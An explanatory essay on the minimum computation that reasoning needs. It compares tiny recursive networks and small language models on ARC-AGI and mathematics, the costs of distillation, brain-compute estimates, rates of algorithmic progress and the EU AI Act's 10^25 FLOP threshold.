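**3.1 × 17,000 bits ≈ 53,000 gates**

A chip uses hundreds or thousands of gates to perform one FLOP, so this minimum equals a few hundred FLOP at most. The smallest model in the European Commission's examples uses about 10^12 FLOP to process 1,000 tokens. The true minimum could be almost anywhere between these two figures.

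Stronger theorems describe how difficulty grows with the size of a problem. For example, the time needed to solve chess on an n × n board provably grows exponentially with n, but the theorem gives no minimum for the ordinary 8 × 8 board. Results about the hardest cases are also irrelevant here, since people cannot solve those cases either.

More memory can also reduce the computation needed. A table listing the right answer to every possible question would need almost no calculation, but it would be far too large to build. Carlsmith excludes this kind of machine by assuming that memory is adequate but not unrealistically abundant. Any minimum number of FLOP would therefore apply only under stated limits on memory, training and the share of errors allowed.

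Finding the smallest possible system is also difficult because no general procedure can find the shortest program that produces a given result. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems don't even have a fastest program, because for every program that solves them, a much faster one exists. Blum's examples are artificial, and reasoning may not behave like them. Upper bounds on the computation reasoning needs are much easier to establish, because a single working system is enough to prove one. Researchers can lower these bounds by building smaller systems and testing what they can do.

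## How well do very small models reason?

A network with 7 million parameters solved about 45% of a well-known set of reasoning puzzles. DeepSeek's R1, with almost 100,000 times as many parameters, solved 16%. Some reasoning therefore needs very few parameters. But the small network can only solve these puzzles, and its training included the worked examples that come with each test puzzle. Small language models can do far more, though many get part of their ability from larger models.

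### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to test how well a system learns a new rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids that follow the same hidden rule. In one example from *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025), a green line grows until it meets a red one, turning whenever it hits a wall. The solver applies the rule to a new grid of up to 30 × 30 cells. It usually gets two attempts, and every cell must be correct.

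ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, publishes some tasks for practice and keeps others off the internet to check developers' claims.

The best language models have almost solved ARC-AGI-1. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5*. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already scored 98% at $0.52 per task, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Google announced that the same model scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2. Part of this success may come from familiarity with the format. ARC Prize (2025) found that Gemini 3 used the puzzles' usual colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the puzzles nor colours.

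### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes HRM, a network of 27 million parameters that improves its answer to a puzzle over many rounds instead of writing out its reasoning in words. It has a fast module and a slow one, each with lists of numbers as its working state. In each cycle, the fast module updates its state twice, using the puzzle and the slow module's state, and then the slow module updates once. After two cycles, the model produces a complete grid from the slow module's state and scores whether to stop. If it continues, both states carry over to the next round.

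Each module has four layers, so 16 rounds amount to a very deep network:

**4 layers × 3 updates × 2 cycles × 16 rounds = 384 layers**

During training, the program compares the grid with the right answer and adjusts the parameters after every round. HRM learned from about 1,000 tasks and no text. Wang and colleagues made up to 1,000 variants of each task by rotating, reflecting and recolouring the grids. In the test, HRM also answers the variants, reverses the changes and takes a majority vote. It scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, against 34.5% for o3-mini-high, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

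In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize tested HRM on tasks that are not online. It scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-1 run cost $148.50 for 100 tasks, including training. The drop from 40% on the public tasks was at the high end of normal variation. The 32% score reflects real ability, because ARC Prize would have expected about 10% or less if the model had merely fitted the public tasks.

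ARC Prize then changed one part of the system at a time to see where the ability came from. The hierarchy mattered little. An ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models, came within about 5 percentage points of HRM at the same size, even without tuning. Repeated refinement mattered much more. Allowing two rounds instead of one raised the score by 13 points, and eight rounds doubled it. Most of this benefit came from refinement during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds but tested with only one still beat a model trained with one by more than 15 points.

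Most of HRM's performance came from training on the example pairs of the evaluation puzzles, which don't include the answers it must give. When ARC Prize trained it on those pairs alone, leaving out 560 other tasks, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% with the full training set.

When it answers, HRM receives only the new grid and a label that identifies the puzzle, without the examples, so it must have learned the rule for that label in training. It cannot be used on a new puzzle without being trained again.

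### The Tiny Recursive Model

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) removes the hierarchy but keeps the refinement. Its Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is a single two-layer network with about 7 million parameters. It works with three sets of numbers: the question x, the current answer y and a scratchpad z.

1. The network updates z six times, each time from x, y and the previous z.
2. It updates y once, from y and z. Leaving out x signals that the job is now to revise the answer.
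3. It repeats both steps twice more, which makes 21 passes through the same two layers.
4. It carries y and z into another round, for up to 16 rounds.

Training adjusts the parameters after each round. The backward pass covers only the last of the three repeats, which saves memory. The network also learns to predict whether its answer is correct, so training can move to another puzzle early.

TRM scored 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Training took about three days on four H100 chips, or 288 chip-hours. The *Less is More* preprint gives the cost as under $500, but at $2 per chip-hour it would be $576. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, the run took about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly one seven-thousandth of Kimi K2's pre-training. ARC Prize retrained the model with the published code and got 40% on ARC-AGI-1 and 6.2% on ARC-AGI-2.

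After training on 1,000 puzzles, a two-layer network solved 87.4% of very hard Sudokus, while a four-layer network with about the same total depth solved 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks memorise such a small training set instead of learning the rules, but she says she has no theory of why recursion helps so much.

"Tiny" describes the network better than it describes the computation. Each run passes a grid of 900 cells through the network 336 times:

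**2 × 7 × 10^6 parameters × 900 cells × 336 passes ≈ 4.2 × 10^12 FLOP**

The model does this for 1,000 variants of the puzzle and chooses its answer by vote, which takes about 4 × 10^15 FLOP in total. Kimi K3 could write 20,000 tokens with the same computation.

The parameter count also leaves out the puzzle labels. Every variant of every training task has its own label, a list of 512 numbers that the model learns:

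**960 tasks × 1,000 variants × 512 numbers ≈ 490 million**

Only one label is in use at a time, so the labels add almost nothing to the computation, but they make the full system about 70 times larger than its headline size.

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) tested a copy of the model that ARC Prize had trained. Without the vote, the model's score fell from 40% to 29.25%. With a blank or wrong label, it solved nothing. This is to be expected, because the label is the model's only source of information about the rule. A person who saw the new grid without the examples would fail too.

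More surprisingly, they found that the trained model had already solved 38.25% of puzzles after the first recursion step, compared with 40.5% after the last. It therefore does little step-by-step reasoning on these puzzles. Models use the loop more on other puzzles. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), HRM and two other looping networks kept correcting cells over 16 steps, while networks without the loop stayed above 30 wrong cells.

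### CompressARC: learning from a single puzzle

Liao and Gu's CompressARC trains a new network of only 76,000 parameters for each puzzle, using no data except that puzzle. It relies on the idea that the shortest description of the known grids will probably also fill in the missing one correctly.

The network turns a set of random numbers into a complete puzzle, including the missing answer. Training adjusts the network and its input to minimise a total length:

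**length ≈ bits to specify the input + bits to correct errors in the known grids**

The missing grid does not count towards the errors, so the network can put anything there, and whatever it produces becomes the answer. In one puzzle, the solver must colour boxes according to their position. After 50 steps, the network had copied the dividing lines, and by step 350 it gave each side the right colour. At the end, its input held little more than the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is close to how a person would state the rule.

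CompressARC solved 20% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming graphics card. A standard image network trained on one puzzle at a time solved 0.75%. Most of that difference comes from CompressARC's design. Liao and Gu built in the fact that rotating or recolouring a puzzle leaves its rule unchanged, and they chose the network's operations using the public training puzzles. So although CompressARC was not pre-trained, its design includes knowledge about the puzzles.

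The RTX 4070 it runs on peaks at about 2.9 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so 20 minutes could use up to 3.5 × 10^16 FLOP, eight times as much as TRM's vote.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | About 4% |
| TRM, developer's result | 7 million, plus labels | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| TRM, trained by ARC Prize | 7 million, plus labels | 40% | 6.2% |
| HRM, developers' result | 27 million, plus labels | 40.3% | 5.0% |
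| HRM, hidden tasks | 27 million, plus labels | 32% | 2% |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | Not published | 98% | 77.1% |

The small models cost ARC Prize about three times as much per ARC-AGI-1 task as Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $1.48 for HRM and $1.76 for TRM. HRM's price includes its training, and TRM's probably does too, while Google spreads the cost of training Gemini over all its customers.

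### Does the skill carry over to other problems?

There is little sign that very small models learn rules they can apply to puzzles of other sizes. In *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026), a Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) trained on ordinary 9 × 9 Sudokus solved 63.5% of them but none of the much easier 4 × 4 ones, and it could not accept larger grids. A person who understood the rules would find the 4 × 4 puzzles trivial. The paper proposes a network of 2 million parameters that is built to treat the symbols as interchangeable, which the HRM failed to learn.

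TRM has a similar problem. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a separate network for each kind of puzzle, and the version that did best on Sudoku solved no mazes. However, the model can adapt to new puzzles of a familiar kind. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, McGovern (2025) trained it on 1,280 public tasks for more than 700,000 steps. After only 12,500 further steps on a contest's tasks, it scored 6.67% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The score is low, but some of what the model learned in the earlier training evidently carried over.

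Solving these puzzles is weaker evidence of reasoning than their reputation suggests. Liao and Gu list a program that searched through combinations of hand-written rules and scored 40% on a private set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks without any learning. An ordinary Sudoku program solves hard puzzles in a fraction of a second with no learned parameters. Language models that score zero when they must write out the Sudoku solution directly can often write such a program.

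HRM and TRM show that a small network can learn a search-like procedure from about 1,000 examples. A 27-million-parameter network without the loop could not do this for Sudoku. These results are good evidence that large models use far more parameters than some reasoning tasks need, but they don't help much in estimating how many parameters a system would need to handle unfamiliar problems of every kind.

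*Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) extends these networks to problems with several valid answers. Its ARC-AGI model took five days to train on eight gaming graphics cards.

### Small language models

VibeThinker-1.5B, from the Chinese social-media company Weibo, is a more general test because it reads problems in words and writes out its reasoning. Its developers put the cost at about $7,800. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) reports that it scored 74.4% on AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest for school pupils, while DeepSeek R1 scored 70.0%. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the lead is little more than one problem, but matching R1 with less than a four-hundredth of its parameters is still impressive.

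The $7,800 covers only post-training. Weibo started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model that Alibaba had already trained on text and mathematics. Alibaba's reports suggest about 19 trillion tokens in all:

**6 × 1.5 × 10^9 × 19 × 10^12 ≈ 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP**

At 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s and $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $240,000, which is 30 times the advertised figure but still tiny by the standards of frontier models.

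Running the model takes even less computation. Writing 20,000 tokens on a contest problem uses roughly 10^14 FLOP, including attention. That is about a fortieth of what TRM uses on one ARC puzzle, and about what a brain does in a tenth of a second by Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s.

Its successor has 3 billion parameters. *VibeThinker-3B* (2026) claims results on a par with leading models in many tasks where a program can check the answer, mainly mathematics and coding. The model scored 70.2 on a knowledge-heavy benchmark, or 72.9 with an extra procedure, clearly behind the largest models. The developers ran these tests themselves, and strong results on checkable problems may not extend to work whose answers are hard to check.

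*HRM-Text* (2026) describes a cheaper model, trained from scratch, that applies the looping idea to language. It has a billion parameters and was trained on 40 billion tokens. According to a second summary of the paper, training took 46 hours on 16 H100 chips, or about $1,500 at $2 per chip-hour. The model scored 84.5% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 56.2% on MATH, a harder set. By comparison, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 2B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP and would cost about $600,000.

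HRM-Text achieved this saving partly by training only on pairs of instructions and responses instead of raw web text. Such pairs are much more like the test questions than web text is. Developers often generate them with larger models, and if HRM-Text's pairs were made that way, the $1,500 excludes the largest expense, which is producing the training data.

### What distillation hides

In distillation, a small "student" model may learn to match the probabilities that a large "teacher" model gives to every possible next token, which contain more information than the single token that appears in a text. More simply, it may train on the teacher's written solutions. Either way, it receives clean, worked-out reasoning that is rare in ordinary text and would take a lot of computation to discover by trial and error.

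In DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. The same starting model scored 47.0% when trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead. The cost of training the first model does not include the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 and R1 or of the research behind them.

VibeThinker-1.5B learned partly from larger models. Alibaba had used a 72-billion-parameter model to write some of the mathematical text in the training data for VibeThinker's base model, and VibeThinker's own post-training starts with distillation.

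A student model runs without its teacher, but the teacher may account for most of the cost of creating the first student. A developer who already has a teacher can spread its cost over many students, so each additional small model costs little.

### A "cognitive core" that looks facts up

Andrej Karpathy has proposed that a reasoning model could keep the procedures for thinking but leave out most factual knowledge and look it up instead. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025, he suggested that in perhaps 20 years such a "cognitive core" might need only about a billion parameters. He thinks today's models are so large partly because they memorise vast amounts of poor-quality web text, and that relying on memory may make them worse at unfamiliar problems.

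Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found in 2024 that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A model with a billion parameters could therefore hold 2 × 10^9 bits, twice Thomas Landauer's estimate of what an adult remembers. Looking things up would also take little computation. Reading a 10,000-token document would take it about 2 × 10^13 FLOP, as much as Kimi K3 needs for 100 tokens.

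VibeThinker-3B offers some evidence that reasoning needs a smaller model than knowledge does, because its reasoning scores are much closer to those of larger models than its knowledge score is. But its developers did not separate the two abilities. The model learned mathematics from an enormous amount of text, and it still holds the theorems and standard tricks that contest problems require. Its weaker general knowledge does not show that it could reason in a field it had never studied.

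ARC Prize argues that current systems' reasoning is tied to the underlying model's knowledge, and that separating the two will take new ideas. It says today's models can reliably automate a task only if they have enough knowledge of the field and can check their answers. The tiny puzzle networks are consistent with this view, because although they store no facts about the world, their skill is tied just as closely to the puzzles they trained on.

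Search can supply a missing fact only if the searcher knows what to look for. A doctor who has never heard of a disease is unlikely to look it up, and a mathematician often solves a problem by recognising that it resembles an old one. The core would therefore need a broad outline of many subjects, and nobody knows how much of a large model's size that outline accounts for. A useful experiment would give a billion-parameter model a search tool and problems from a field missing from its training, then compare its results with those of a large model trained on that field.

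## Why is so much more being spent than the lowest estimates require?

The lowest estimates are for one system whose design is already known. Companies are buying enough computing to run millions of copies and to do the experiments needed to design the next model. Researchers disagree about whether a single frontier model needs as much computation as developers give it.

### Speeds and totals

The first table compares speeds, using the chips in van Berkel's rack.

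| | FLOP/s | Multiple of the brain estimate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10^15 | 1 | Estimated, plausibly 10^13 to 10^17 |
| One current AI chip | 7 × 10^15 | 7 | Theoretical peak |
| 1 GW of such chips | 4 × 10^21 | 4 million | Theoretical peak |
| 175 GW in orbit | 7 × 10^23 | 700 million | Announced |

With SemiAnalysis' 16-bit speeds, the three figures for chips would be about a third as large.

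The second table compares the computation that goes into learning.

| | FLOP | Multiple of the lifetime estimate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human life to age 32 | 10^24 | 1 | Estimated, plausibly 10^22 to 10^26 |
| Kimi K2, pre-training | 3 × 10^24 | 3 | Estimated from the developer's figures |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 | Estimated |
| 100 days on a gigawatt site | 1.4 × 10^28 | 14,000 | Theoretical, at 40% utilization |

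A person's brain is estimated to perform about 10^24 FLOP in growing up, which would cost about $1.4 million at rental prices. This is less computation than was used to train Kimi K2, an open model whose final run would cost about $4 million at the same prices. If the estimate is roughly right, thousands of organisations could pay for as much computation as a person's brain performs in growing up, but they lack a method for turning it into a person's abilities.

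The lifetime figure leaves out evolution's contribution, and the top of its range is a fifth of Grok 4's total training computation. The figure therefore does not show that $4 million buys human-level AI, or that Kimi K2 has learned as much as an adult.

### One reasoner or a billion

Most of the gap in speed disappears once the computing is divided among users. Suppose a billion people each had one brain's worth of computing running day and night:

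**10^9 people × 10^15 FLOP/s ÷ (4 × 10^21 FLOP/s per GW) = 250 GW**

By coincidence, that is Altman's reported goal for 2033. Today's chatbots need much less. ChatGPT probably has close to a billion weekly users, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If each had a model with 100 billion active parameters process 10,000 tokens a day, the work would come to:

**10^9 people × 10^4 tokens × 2 × 10^11 FLOP ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP per day, or 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s**

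At 10% utilization, about 60 megawatts of chips could do this. Long conversations and busy hours might multiply that several times, but it would still be a small part of the 1.9 GW that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. AI agents that work for hours on a task use far more computation. At a million tokens per person per day, the same users would need 6 GW.

Company spending also suggests that serving users was not the main cost. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $2 billion on inference and $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. At Anthropic, serving paying and free users accounted for about a third of computing costs in the first half of 2026.

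Having many users can also raise the cost of training. A developer can train a small model for much longer than is efficient for training alone, because the result is cheaper to run. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Villalobos and Atkinson found in 2023 that making a model ten times cheaper to run takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much training computation. The extra training is worthwhile only if the model will answer a great many requests.

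### Paying to find out what works

As at MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs made up only a small part of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its estimate for OpenAI relies on press reports of the company's total spending and could be well off.

Experiments are expensive partly because small ones can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other methods show their value only in larger models. Epoch AI thinks, for example, that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time.

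A competitor that learns what worked can skip many of these experiments, and Epoch AI suggests it could replicate a frontier model for a fraction of the original cost. This partly explains how DeepSeek and Moonshot got so much from small runs. But experiments don't explain why the final runs have grown so large.

### Knowledge and wasteful learning

Language models need far more text than people do. By a common estimate, children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as many. Yet the child's brain performs much more computation for each word:

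**10^15 FLOP/s × 4 × 10^8 s ÷ 10^8 words = 4 × 10^15 FLOP per word**

Kimi K2 used about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, a twenty-thousandth as much as the child. The comparison is rough because most of the child's computation goes into seeing, moving and other brain functions. But it does show that a learner can use text inefficiently and still use computation efficiently.

Comparing models with each other gives better evidence of waste. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam across many subjects, to compare 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th. Among major developers, the computation needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold.

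Better data probably explains much of this. Epoch AI cites the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that developers have moved from raw web text to filtered and synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. Distillation can save even more. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training computation, not counting what it took to train the teacher.

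Broad knowledge is harder to separate from reasoning. Mertens and colleagues found that methods shared across the industry had become 11 times as efficient on MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and 7.5 times as efficient on MMLU-Pro, which requires more facts. If knowledge depends on scale more than reasoning does, we would expect a larger gain on MATH Level 5. But the difference is small, and developers may have worked harder on mathematics.

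### The price of arriving first

If better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, a $500 million training run would cost about $167 million a year later, even on the same chips at the same price. A company that trains now would be paying about $333 million more to have the result a year earlier.

The lead that this spending buys is short. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many tests into one scale, on which the best score rose by about 0.55 units a year. The top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* adds that frontier abilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year, which puts pressure on companies to keep improving.

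Competition therefore explains well why companies spend now instead of waiting. It is hard to say how much it adds to total spending, because rising demand would also lead them to buy more computing. Anthropic, for example, already has more demand than it can serve.

### Does scale replace ideas or produce ability?

Some researchers see the large data centres as a substitute for ideas that nobody has had yet. One version of this view is Byrnes' idea of an undiscovered brain-like algorithm. The lifetime estimate and GPT-5 both give the view some support. Before GPT-5, OpenAI had used about 100 times as much training computation for each new generation of GPT as for the one before, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5 but beat it on a range of tests, according to the *International AI Safety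 Report 2026*.

Others think that scale itself produces ability. Their main evidence is scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that, when data and model size grow together in the best proportions, a model's prediction error follows roughly this pattern:

**error ∝ (training computation)^−0.05**

Ten times as much computation lowers prediction error by about 11%, but small improvements in prediction can mean large gains on exams. Mertens and colleagues found that tenfold computation multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. They attribute 80 to 90% of the best models' performance to training computation.

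They may attribute too large a share to scale. They report that the computation used to train the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Multiplying that by 5,000 gives about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a later model. If GPT-4.5 took no more computation than Grok 4, the growth was at most about 600-fold. Scale would still outweigh the 7.5-fold gain from shared methods, but by less.

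Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson*, drawing on 70 years of AI research, that general methods able to use more computation eventually perform best. Researchers keep building their own knowledge into their programs because it helps within the life of a project. Over a slightly longer period, computation becomes so much cheaper that simpler methods outperform those programs. Chess and Go are his best-known examples. Sutton's argument still allows an important role for new ideas, since somebody has to invent the general methods.

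*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares transformers with LSTMs, the older design they replaced, by training both at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The better design's advantage grew with scale, so a laboratory with little computing power would have underestimated it.

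For the methods tried so far, the evidence favours the view that scale produces ability. It cannot rule out a method that needs far less computation, because a scaling law describes only the kind of system researchers fitted it to.

### How fast does training become more efficient?

An algorithm is more efficient if it needs less computation to reach the same level of performance. Published estimates of how much algorithmic efficiency improves each year range from 3-fold to 60-fold, largely because they measure different things.

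The 3-fold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and measured only how well the models predicted text after pre-training. The computation needed to reach a given result halved about every 8.4 months.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has a central estimate of 6-fold, based on its combined scale of ability. Families of Llama models trained in the same way show how much ability rises with computation alone (0.168 units for each 2.7-fold increase). Whatever improvement remains at the frontier, 0.297 units a year, counts as better methods:

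**e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 times less computation per year**

The answer changes a lot with the choice of family. Llama 2 gives 4-fold and Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimated how quickly the computation later developers need to match an existing model falls. He included post-training and distilled models, both of which help developers catch up faster. For each level of ability, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less computation than any before. The computation needed fell 16-fold a year by the median of these lines and about 60-fold by a weighted average.

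| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in computation | Time for a 10^26 FLOP result to need only 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 25 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Frontier models, without distilled ones | 6-fold | 15 months |
| Scher, median | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 10 months |
| Scher, weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 60-fold | 7 months |

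Scher's individual trend lines range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and a critic saw that spread as a sign that the method is unreliable. The critic also suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were largely responsible for the result. Without them the average fell to 44-fold, while the median stayed at 16-fold. Later models may also score better because their developers tuned them to the tests. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2-fold and 200-fold.

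All these figures may mix up better methods with larger runs. The 3-fold rate implies that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the changes on small models and found a combined gain of only 7.9-fold. They can explain most of the rest by extrapolating two changes whose benefit grows with scale, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data. But they extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP from experiments that used at most about 10^18. Ho and colleagues had looked for this kind of effect in their own data and found it negligible.

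An Epoch AI researcher who worked on both the 3-fold and 6-fold estimates now guesses 10-fold, with a range from 2-fold to 50-fold. The low end is the safer assumption for someone training a small model from scratch, and Scher's figures are more relevant to a company copying a rival.

### Why cheaper computation can raise the bill

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because steam power became worth using for more purposes. AI computing could follow the same pattern. If the price of a task falls to a tenth of what it was and people buy 20 times as many tasks, total spending doubles.

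The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Those figures include the effects of cheaper chips and changes in pricing. Total spending rose over roughly the same period. OpenAI's commitments for 2026 are about three times its 2025 budget.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares better training methods to a larger fleet of chips. Developers could use these methods to save money, but the computation in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade, so here too they have mostly used the methods to build better models.

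Another reason to spend more is that some methods work best at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise ability only when there is enough training computation to use them. In that case, a breakthrough would make additional chips more valuable.

None of this proves that efficiency caused the spending, since companies might have spent as much without it. Jevons' effect also has limits. Cheaper computation would reduce total spending if people ran out of uses for AI, or if a new method worked equally well on small machines.

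### Rules triggered by training computation

Some laws use training computation to decide which models need close supervision. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and counts as posing systemic risk. Its developer has extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

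At the rental prices used for Kimi K2, a training run at the 10^25 FLOP threshold costs about $14 million. Kimi K2 falls well below that threshold, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's pre-training comes so close to it that post-training could easily take the model over. A system that learned as efficiently as a person would need only a tenth of the threshold, by the central estimate of the brain's lifetime computation.

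Critics argue that capable systems will increasingly fall below any fixed compute threshold. At the rates in the table, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would need less than 10^25 within seven months to just over two years. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and that controlling AI through computation would probably become infeasible if a single gaming card could train a dangerous model. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that progress at small scale has been much slower, this will take longer than the headline rates suggest, at least for models trained without help from a larger one.

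Developers can also make models more capable without much more training. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computation on each answer. Existing thresholds don't count any of the computation used for inference. Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the link between computation and danger is uncertain and changes quickly.

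Another complaint is that the threshold covers too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local companies, MLex reported in 2025, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision that would also let developers contest the classification. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change by April 2026. Raising the threshold would reduce paperwork for ordinary models, but more of the efficient, capable ones would also fall below it.

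Defenders reply that the threshold is only a first filter. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call it the best current tool for deciding which models to examine, and say that regulators should add tests of what a model can do. Computation is easy to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. The AI Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent, and amend the threshold without a new law.

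In principle, these powers answer much of the objection, but the Commission has to notice a capable small model before designating it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses test results from about 7,000 model versions to estimate the best scores that developers reach with a given amount of pre-training. A regulator could use such estimates to see when a threshold had gone out of date.

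Heim and Koessler also consider "effective compute", which counts better methods as well as FLOP, a promising measure. To use it, regulators would have to agree on how fast methods improve. After three years, a run of 10^25 FLOP would count for 27 times as much if methods improved 3-fold a year, and about 4,100 times as much if they improved 16-fold a year.
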